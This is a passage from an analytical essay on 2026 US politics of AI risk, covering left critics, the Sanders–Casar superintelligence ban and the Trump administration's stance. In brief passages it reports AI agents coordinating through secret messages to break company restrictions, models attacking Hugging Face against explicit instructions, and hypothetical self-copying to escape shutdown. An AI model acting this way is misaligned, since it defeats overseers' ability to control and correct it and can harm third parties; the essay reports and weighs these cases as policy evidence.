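But a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates. If the camera does detect lies, the critic who feared for workers' secrets was right, even if the warning gave the camera free publicity. Anyone who calls extinction warnings criti-hype is therefore assuming that the danger isn't real, and still needs to argue for that.

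### Why people distrust the industry

The technology industry has given people good reasons for suspicion. Before AI it promoted cryptocurrency, and then the metaverse, a virtual world where people were supposed to work and socialize. Doctorow pointed out in Pluralistic (2023) that Morgan Stanley had promoted cryptocurrency as a huge growth opportunity in 2021 and 2022 and was now calling AI a $6 trillion opportunity. By his December 2025 speech the figure was $13 trillion. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't think of AI as autocomplete, told Transformer that the industry has "a credibility problem" because it spent about a decade on cryptocurrencies that appear "completely useless" for production.

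The term "artificial intelligence" itself began as a sales device. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who recalled in 1973 that he had invented it while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Predictions of doom also have a poor record. Phillips mentions fears about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and a particle accelerator creating a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

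The industry's past failures justify asking for evidence before believing a company. But they are a poor guide to whether AI works, partly because the critics' list leaves out successes such as search engines and smartphones. Unlike the metaverse, AI is also something many people in both parties use regularly.

### Does "it predicts the next word" settle what AI can do?

A chatbot does produce its answers one word or fragment at a time, and Doctorow shows how this can cause errors in code. Programmers build software from shared collections of code called libraries, whose names tend to follow a pattern. When a library has an irregular name, a model may instead write one that fits the pattern. Attackers know this, so they publish malicious code under that name and wait for programs to load it. The error looks like correct code, so a tired reviewer can easily miss it.

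Predicting the next word can require more than simple abilities, because some words are very hard to predict. If a page reads "417 × 286 =", the right continuation is 119,262, which a system might have memorized. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than people have ever written down. A system that reliably completed those multiplications would have to be multiplying, even though it only ever predicted the next digit. Researchers have to test a system to find out whether training produced a real method or a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases.

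Bender and Koller describe some good tests of this kind. BERT, a language model from Google, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added examples that negated one part of the originals, its score fell to chance, so it had probably been relying on telltale words. This is strong evidence about a model from 2018, but it can't show what later models do.

The first premise of the argument has also become less accurate, because developers now train chatbots on people's ratings and computer-checked problems as well as on text. Bender and Koller said that a learner able to use such checks on Java code would have "partial grounding", meaning some connection between the code and what it does. Developers supply much of what the Java example left out when they run programs a model has written and reward it for the ones that work. Bender could reply that a passed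 check or a good rating captures very little of what people mean by their words. That may be true, but the disagreement is then about how much meaning these systems learn rather than whether they can learn any.

### Is "it cannot understand" a fact or a definition?

Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent, and they conclude that a system with no access to intents can't understand. No performance could refute this. They said that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as models trained on translations, then accurate translation would turn out not to require understanding.

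But they also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", as the octopus did with the bear. This is an empirical claim, but a loose one, because a defender can always say that the tests a system has passed weren't sensitive enough.

Critics who move from "it doesn't understand" to "it can't do your job" have switched, often without noticing, from a claim about the definition of understanding to a prediction about what AI can do. Their political argument depends on the prediction, because the definition has no consequences for an employer or a hospital. If a program finds tumors as well as a radiologist does, the radiologist's job is at risk whether or not the program understands what a tumor is.

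### Does a seller's motive show that a claim is false?

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative. It doesn't make the warning false. Suppose somebody thinks that there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and also thinks that the companies would warn about it with 90% probability in either case, because warnings are good for business. After hearing a warning, the chance of danger should be

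(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1,

exactly what it was before. The cynic is right to ignore the warning but has no grounds for lowering the estimate to zero. If the companies were only half as likely to issue a warning when there was no danger, the same calculation would give 18%.

Warnings from people with nothing to sell therefore carry more weight. Phillips points to independent academics, whistleblowers, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system rather than extinction. One whistleblower, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI's builders sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Someone who quits has less reason to promote the company, but independent and sincere people can still be wrong.

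The critics also argue against the danger itself. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and others like him speak in good faith, but argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers talk as if it had goals because this helps predict its behavior, then mistakenly treat these supposed goals as real causes that could produce new ones, such as a wish not to be switched off.

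Seymour grants that talk of goals "predicts well in a range of tested circumstances", and is right that this doesn't prove a model wants anything. But a model can be dangerous without wanting anything. A broken thermostat can overheat a house, and a program that copied itself to other computers whenever it was about to be shut down would be hard to stop, whether or not it had a goal in any deeper sense. The risk depends on whether dangerous patterns of behavior occur, and whether they persist in situations that nobody has tested.

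### How the critics reply

Merchant's September essay defends a version of the view that relies much less on AI being weak. He tells readers that AI won't go rogue and kill them, but he calls the technology sophisticated and says it could disrupt many existing systems, especially in cybersecurity. He accepts that companies have let their systems commit "felony hacks" and have supplied governments with automatically generated lists of people to kill. He argues that AI did these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to, so the public should worry most about the companies. This argument is strong where people chose the outcome, as with the kill lists. It is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models, according to Phillips, went online despite explicit instructions not to. OpenAI may well be to blame, but its staff hadn't directed the models to do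 it.

Doctorow's emphasis has shifted similarly. In the December speech, "AI can't do your job" was central. By the following June, in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) called the question of whether AI can do your job a blind alley and said that what a machine does matters far less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to". He still thinks the products fall short of what the salesmen promise. But this question about power would be just as important if the products delivered, and people on the left who take extinction seriously ask it too.

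Merchant also gives up part of the claim about distraction. He thinks the fear of extinction spread in 2026, after most people had ignored it for years, because the public had seen how the companies behave and what data centers cost. He suggests that this fear may help the movement against the companies. Twelve days later he was more pessimistic, writing that the extinction story was winning and left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

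The November ballot measures fit his first essay better. If talk of extinction crowded out local concerns, those concerns should have faded in the fall of 2026, when the warnings were all over the news. But voters sided against data centers in nearly every measure. The margins might have been larger without the warnings, and votes on data centers can't show whether the warnings drew attention away from surveillance or the treatment of data workers.

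## The left politicians and writers who say AI is powerful and dangerous

Bernie Sanders distrusts the AI companies as much as Cory Doctorow and Emily Bender do, but he believes much of what they say about their products. In February 2026 he told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026). He and Greg Casar think AI is powerful, and that leaving it to a few private owners makes it dangerous. In September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

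### Ownership and control

Sanders and Casar argue that whoever owns AI will collect most of the wealth and political power it creates. Casar has said that AI will turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" while making millions of Americans poorer, and has urged Democrats to become "AI populists" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). They also argue that nobody, including the owners, can reliably control the most advanced systems.

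These arguments call for different policies. Ownership would matter a great deal if a company could fully control a superintelligence, but one that nobody could control would be equally dangerous whether its owner was public or private. Sanders has proposed laws of both kinds. Cappelletti reported that Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a public investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Sanders introduced the ban in September. The two bills are in tension because a public fund that held AI stock would lose money whenever the government slowed the industry down.

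Sanders's evidence improved over the year. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on new data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists among the bill's findings Elon Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about entry-level office work. Left critics call this kind of reliance on sellers' forecasts criti-hype.

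By September, Sen. Bernie Sanders could cite actual events. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. A company has less reason to invent an embarrassing incident than a flattering forecast, so the incident is better evidence. But it shows only that current systems can break rules, not how close superintelligence is.

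Sen. Bernie Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted the March bill for different reasons. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders spoke about the future of humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez spoke about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. The critics' complaint that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harm therefore doesn't fit this bill well.

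### Exaggeration and real danger

Leigh Phillips defended Sanders against the left critics in Jacobin in September 2026. Phillips accepts that the industry's record invites suspicion, but points out that in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" a wolf does eventually come. The boy's false alarms are harmful because the villagers stop checking. Showing that a company has exaggerated therefore doesn't replace examining the evidence about AI.

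This is right, but it only removes a bad reason for dismissing the danger. Past false alarms should still make a villager think the next alarm is less likely to be true. But even with a 10% chance of a wolf, it's worth getting out of bed if losing the sheep would be more than ten times as bad as getting up. By the same reasoning, a modest chance of catastrophe can justify precautions that take little effort, such as safety tests. A permanent ban would sacrifice much more, so justifying it requires either a higher probability or a much larger loss.

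The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors new technology, criticized Sanders and Casar's plan the day they announced it. It argued that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices for families (ITIF, 2026). Sanders and Casar would answer that human extinction outweighs all of these, which is true if the chance of extinction is more than tiny.

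Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked on X how AI would kill everyone, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory and make a virus. It's a fair question, because a warning with no mechanism is hard to test. Phillips's essay partly avoids the question by arguing that AI could be far more dangerous than the skeptics admit even if extinction is implausible. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, has shifted its focus from ethical concerns to weaknesses in cyberdefense and other catastrophic risks. Dangers short of extinction support strict regulation, but they give less support to a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is hard to justify without a risk of extinction.

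### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Its main provisions are:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, which the text defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
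- A ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.
- An immediate pause on advanced AI, defined as systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
- A requirement that companies then obtain a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, submit their plans before development and get approval before release.
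- Up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law, and for companies a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.
- A duty on the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements that ban superintelligence.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in September. The summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement also covered systems that only match human performance, but Stan and other reporters describe the bill itself as covering systems that exceed it.

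The threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach in under 12 days. The number of operations is easier to measure than intelligence, but it measures the computation used in training and doesn't directly measure what the system can do. As developers find more efficient methods, they will be able to train equally capable systems below the threshold.

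How long the pause lasts also depends on who is president. A president who wanted AI development to resume could staff the department quickly and write light rules, while one who wanted it stopped could leave posts empty and keep the pause going for years.

The ban on precursor traits may matter more than either the ban on superintelligence or the pause. Del Schlangen quotes the bill's text in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can do both, so by their account the bill would outlaw the leading systems of 2026.

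Schlangen thinks this is a serious defect. Sanders might call it the point of the bill, since he has said that a driver racing toward a cliff should "hit the brakes". The new department could also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which might let a company keep a modified system. But the bill's title is misleading if its immediate effect is to ban products that already exist. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call quoted him looking forward to "medical breakthroughs". The bill might or might not allow the systems that produce those, depending on how officials read its list of traits. They would have to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly". Another listed trait is the capacity to deceive humans, and they would have to decide whether a program that bluffs at poker has it.

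Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is a heavier burden when nobody can be sure in advance what a new system will be able to do, because a company might discover a banned trait only after training has produced it.

### Treaties, rivals and the next Congress

Sanders accepts that the United States alone can't prevent superintelligence. He compared the task to nuclear arms control and told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But the bill would not wait for a treaty. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because China could carry on. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the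 Chinese Communist Party, asked for something more modest, an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

On the day of the September 3 announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a much weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them.

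Sanders and Casar's bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, was still a proposal in mid-November. It had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI, which then does the same) would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. According to Reason, the September bill uses that term once and never defines it, so Casar will need a definition. The Democrats' gains in the House should help, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

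### In the states

State politicians working on AI have received less attention. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in early 2026 with AI regulation as a large part of his platform. He told Transformer that voters come up to him worried about what AI can do, and that the subject had moved quickly "from the theoretical to the real". Bores also thinks changing the rules on electricity could make technology companies pay for a cleaner grid. They have almost unlimited money to spend on power, he argued, but they buy it from old coal and oil plants because the government approves that faster than a connection to a renewable source.

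In California, Catherine Bracy's organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups concerned with labor, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The coalition assumes that AI will have profound effects on the economy. Bracy argues in *The Critics are Right* that whether machines will soon equal people doesn't matter politically, because AI is already changing society. This is mostly true for rules on how employers use AI, since a union can object to software that fires people however capable the software is. But the question does matter for a ban on superintelligence, since there is little reason to pass one if superintelligence is impossible.

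### Do left intellectuals dismiss AI?

Bracy joined an argument that Dan Kagan-Kans started in Transformer in February 2026. Kagan-Kans claimed that left-wing intellectuals had convinced themselves that AI is fake, while left-wing politicians took it more seriously because they hear from the public. He compared the intellectuals to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the gas is harmless, just as "it predicts the next word" doesn't show that AI is weak. He warned that people who expect a bubble to burst by itself will not prepare for a technology that lasts.

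Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that most Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often defeat data centers, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He credited much of this to left-liberal criticism, though he acknowledged that AI companies' chief executives had helped by announcing their plans to automate everyone's job. He suspected that people who call the left ignorant want to change the subject.

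Merchant's reply mostly doesn't address whether the left is wrong about what AI can do, since the left could be wrong about that and still be winning the argument over data centers. It is also hard to give left-wing critics so much of the credit, because surveys show that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were in 2023. But Merchant is a poor example of the attitude Kagan-Kans describes. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he said he would not call AI useless and accepted that it can write code.

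Bracy mostly sided with the left's critics because she thinks progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power while the right talks about children, marriage and the soul, which people feel more strongly about. A Future of Life Institute conference in New Orleans persuaded her that the two messages could be combined. There, people from across the "Bernie-to-Bannon" range, almost none of whom she had met before, wrote a joint Pro-Human AI Declaration. She also complained that groups worried about AI catastrophe have more money than hers and criticize the left most harshly.

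The resentment is mutual. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna welcomed the election results as a rejection of data centers and AI boosters, but attacked leading Democrats for drawing closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters. So even after winning elections, the left remains divided over what AI can do and whom to work with.

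### How good is Kagan-Kans's evidence?

Kagan-Kans relies on quotations he selected. He quotes one passage each from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, some remarks by left-wing writers and a podcast host, and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. He doesn't say how many articles on AI these magazines published or how he chose among them. For comparison, he quotes two conservative magazines and praises a third. Someone using the same method could have reached the opposite conclusion by picking the most thoughtful left-wing articles and the silliest right-wing ones.

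The passages are also weaker evidence than he thinks. In most of them, the writer denies that a chatbot understands anything, but, as with Bender's argument about meaning, that doesn't settle how much it can do. The prediction in *n+1* that progress would stall is better evidence for him because it is about ability.

Social media is an especially poor guide to what people believe, because people also post to joke or vent. A self-described historian made a similar point in a comment on Kagan-Kans's essay, arguing that humanities scholars mainly fear for their students' education and say "ChatGPT gets everything wrong" to cope with that fear.

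Kagan-Kans's exceptions are selective too. His example of a leftist with a hopeful vision of technology is the British journalist Aaron Bastani, but he cites a 2019 book and a 2015 remark, both from well before ChatGPT. Aftermath, a video game site that rejects the charge of left-wing ignorance, observed that Bastani doesn't seem to support generative AI.

His claim about politicians has better support, since surveys found that Democratic voters were about as likely as Republicans to expect superhuman AI. But the explanation that politicians learn this from constituents rests largely on what Bores told him, and people who approach a candidate known for regulating AI are more likely than most to be worried about it. Politicians may also have read the polls or followed Sanders's lead.

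### What a proper test would need

To settle the question, a researcher would first classify publications as left-wing or right-wing by some independent measure, such as their readers' politics, and then draw articles about AI at random from each group. The articles should come from the same months because AI changed so much between 2023 and 2026. At least two people who didn't know where an article came from would read it and record separately whether it said that AI lacks understanding, that it can't do some task, that it will stop improving, and that it is dangerous. The researcher would then check whether the readers agreed.

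The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose that half of left-wing articles and 35% of right-wing ones dismiss AI's abilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 166

articles from each side. Articles in the same magazine tend to resemble one another, so the real number would be higher, and 20 magazines would be much better than four.

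Testing the claim about constituents would require different data. The researcher could apply the same categories to speeches and press releases by members of Congress, and compare the results with the number of letters and calls about AI that each office received. If Kagan-Kans is right, members who receive more letters and calls should later start describing AI as more capable.

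## The right that wants fast development

Donald Trump agrees with Bernie Sanders that AI will change the world enormously, but concludes that the United States should build it as fast as possible. On September 21, 2026, he wrote that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself" and promised not to stifle its growth, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). David Sacks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and many conservative commentators take similar positions. They argue that AI will determine which country has the most economic and military power, that China won't wait, that existing law can deal with any harm, and that the companies spreading alarm want rules that would shut out their rivals.

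### Power, China and the law

Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). The June 2026 executive order links national security to "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). Supporters reason that a country with better AI will make discoveries sooner, produce goods more cheaply, and have better weapons and cyberdefenses. They also point to the money already at stake. Stocks slipped on September 14, after AI company leaders called for a slower pace, because a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and building materials.

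The argument about China is that American restraint would hand China the lead. Its strength depends on how long the restraint lasts. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and China continues at full speed. A three-month pause for safety tests would cut the lead to six months, and so would six months of work at half speed. The permanent ban that Sanders wants would eventually erase any lead unless China joined it.

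Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot". If he's right, the country could slow down briefly and still lead, so the case against a slowdown is stronger if the lead is small. His supporters could reply that pauses seldom end on schedule, and the one in Sanders's bill has no fixed end date. They also doubt that China would agree to slow down. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to impede AI, but Stan noted that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced it.

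As for harm, Trump wrote on September 21 that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". Relying on law enforcement works well for familiar crimes such as fraud, where police can find a culprit and courts can compensate the victims, but less well when nobody intended the harm. Federal hacking law mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI's staff hadn't directed its models to attack Hugging Face.

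Very large harms are another problem for this approach. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. The threat of a lawsuit would give it much too little reason to be careful. Supporters of existing law therefore need to believe that damage on that scale is extremely unlikely.

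### What Trump said in September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Trump responded over the next two days:

- September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland: "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," Trump said, but he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported the remarks for the Associated Press.
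- September 13, on the way back to Washington: Trump told reporters that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI and that it would do "more good than bad", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). The article paraphrases the remark about downplaying, so his exact words are unclear.
- September 14, on his social network, Truth Social: Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes these posts.
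- September 14, by telephone: Huang was giving an interview on stage in Los Angeles when Trump called, and he put the president on speaker. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump said, as Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported.

In one post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026), Trump rejected only the idea that "AI is going to take over the World". He made a broader claim with the phrase "all other things bad", which dismisses every danger, including hacking and help with weapons. That claim is hard to reconcile with his assurance a day earlier that he wasn't downplaying concerns, or with his promise a week later that "we will be careful".

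Other Republican leaders were more cautious. Vice President JD Vance said there were "obviously risks to AI" and that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", though he told people not to panic and shared Trump's worry about China. In these remarks, neither man endorsed the broad claim.

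### Sacks and the "psyop"

Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, has made the fullest case that the alarm was manufactured. He blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Basu reported that they tied it to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks also suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, was "orchestrated".

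The economic part of this theory is plausible. Suppose a federal license costs $50 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork. A company that brings in $10 billion a year would spend 0.5% of its revenue on the license, while a start-up that brings in $10 million couldn't afford it. Strict licensing would be even harder on open-source developers, who can't control how people use a model they have downloaded. Rules that apply only to the largest systems would avoid much of this problem.

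Conservative writers took up the theory quickly. Strom (2026) argued in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies* that the companies wanted regulation, less competition and government bailouts. Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new rules. Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Huang suggested that companies selling protection against hackers profit from alarm about AI, since the best way to create demand is "to create a problem". On the left, Brian Merchant makes a very similar argument about "doom marketing", although he wants much more regulation than Huang does.

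Trump's version doesn't fit easily with Sacks's, in which regulation protects the big companies from competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that bankrupt the big companies can't also protect them. Both men could be right if the companies expect light rules but strict ones would ruin them, and Trump did specify regulation that was "strongly implemented".

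Some evidence supports the suspicion. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could coordinate on safety, and companies that can legally coordinate on one thing might find it easier to coordinate on others. But concern inside the industry extends well beyond its chief executives. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a joint letter in July urging the government to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, so they aren't disinterested, but a slowdown could also cost them money.

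Coxon could be right and sincere even if he did plan his resignation with other people, since people who share a belief often coordinate, as Trump and Huang seemed to do on stage. The suspicion about motives also applies to those who dismiss the danger. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, and Nvidia sells the chips that advanced AI runs on. As with the companies' warnings, these interests are a reason to look for independent evidence.

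Sacks also challenged the companies, writing that if their leaders fear superintelligence, they can "agree not to build it". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) treated this challenge as proof that the leaders didn't mean what they said. Sacks is right that the companies can do a lot without Congress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin.

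But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. If it did, it would lose customers and investors while its competitors built the dangerous system anyway. An agreement among all the American laboratories would solve part of this problem, but antitrust law can make such an agreement risky, and it wouldn't bind a new company or a Chinese one. This is why Altman asked the government to help with international coordination. Sacks's challenge is strongest against a company that asks for laws while making no changes of its own.

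### Did the predictions of a rapid takeoff fail?

Sacks had made a more testable argument a year earlier, in August 2025, when he wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. They assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models performed about equally well and the companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models still didn't set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work.

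This was fair evidence against the idea that one company would soon pull away from the rest. It was much weaker evidence against a takeoff at some later date. Suppose somebody thought at the start of 2025 that there was a 50% chance of a takeoff in the next ten years, and that each year was equally likely. After a year without one, the chance should be

0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%.

Close competition does not rule out a takeoff, because several companies could speed up together if they all used AI to do their research. By September 2026, Amodei was citing "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down.

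Sacks's argument also creates a difficulty for his own side. If companies keep overtaking one another, a country that is six months ahead in AI has only a temporary lead. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" makes the most sense if the leader pulls away, and Sacks rejected that forecast.

He could reply that a lead in AI is like a lead in other industries, where a country whose chips and software the rest of the world adopts may keep its customers for decades. The race would then be important even without a takeoff. But a three-month pause is also less likely to erase an advantage that takes many years to build.

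### Can AI be decisive and still be under control?

Supporters of fast development say that AI is powerful enough to decide a contest between nations, but that neither superintelligence nor loss of control is a serious prospect. Both claims can be true. Nuclear weapons transformed the balance of power after 1945 without having any aims of their own, and the claims are easiest to reconcile if AI is a similarly powerful tool. A country that used it well could win a war or become rich, and people would still decide what to use it for.

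Jordan Schachtel takes roughly this view in American Greatness, a conservative website. *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts his essay, which compares the feared AI to Frankenstein's monster. Schachtel thinks "doomers" see models becoming more capable and wrongly infer that something sentient and uncontrollable is coming. But he calls AI "incredibly potent and powerful" and accepts that engineers must test and monitor it, and even restrict it if they "aren't confident about their controls".

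Huang's position is similar. He dismissed predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. Both men therefore accept precautions that would be pointless if Trump's broad claim were true.

Schachtel's objection is mostly about control, and it doesn't settle whether AI will become far more capable than people. Schachtel could be right that no monster exists even if AI became superintelligent, because it might not want to escape or rule anybody.

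One weakness of this reconciliation is that the most valuable uses of AI may be those in which it acts least like a tool. A program that only answers questions leaves every decision to a person. In a cyberwar, a country that waited for a person to approve each step would lose to one that let its systems respond in milliseconds. The more victory depends on speed, the more authority each side has to hand over to its systems, and the harder it becomes to notice and correct a mistake. This would be dangerous even if the systems had no aims of their own.

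Competition makes this worse because each side has a reason to skip tests that would slow it down. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". A supporter of fast development could answer that the United States would be more careful than China, so it is safer for the United States to win. This is a reasonable argument for staying ahead, but anyone who makes it concedes that a careless developer could do great damage.

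The narrow claim, that AI won't take over the world, is therefore consistent with the belief that AI will decide which nation leads. The broad claim is not consistent with that belief, because an AI able to give one country a decisive military advantage over another could also do terrible harm in the hands of a terrorist or a hostile government, even if it always obeyed its user.

### What the administration did

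The administration's early record fits its rhetoric. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the end of Biden's AI policies, a July 2025 plan to remove "onerous regulations" and the December 2025 order against differing state laws. One listed item, another July 2025 order, instead adds a rule that prevents the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

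On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the change as a concession to business.

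Companies could in theory decline. But on June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

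In the same series of posts in which he called the danger a hoax, Trump credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Officials who hold back a model evidently think it could do harm, which contradicts the claim that "all other things bad" are a hoax.

Their actions don't show that they fear loss of control. The June order is mainly about cybersecurity, and a government might delay a model to keep criminals or foreign spies from using it. These actions therefore fit the view of AI as a powerful tool better than they fit Trump's broadest claim or Sanders's fear of a machine that acts independently.

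A grudge against Anthropic could be part of the explanation, but it wouldn't explain the request to OpenAI. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to lift safeguards on the military use of its technology.

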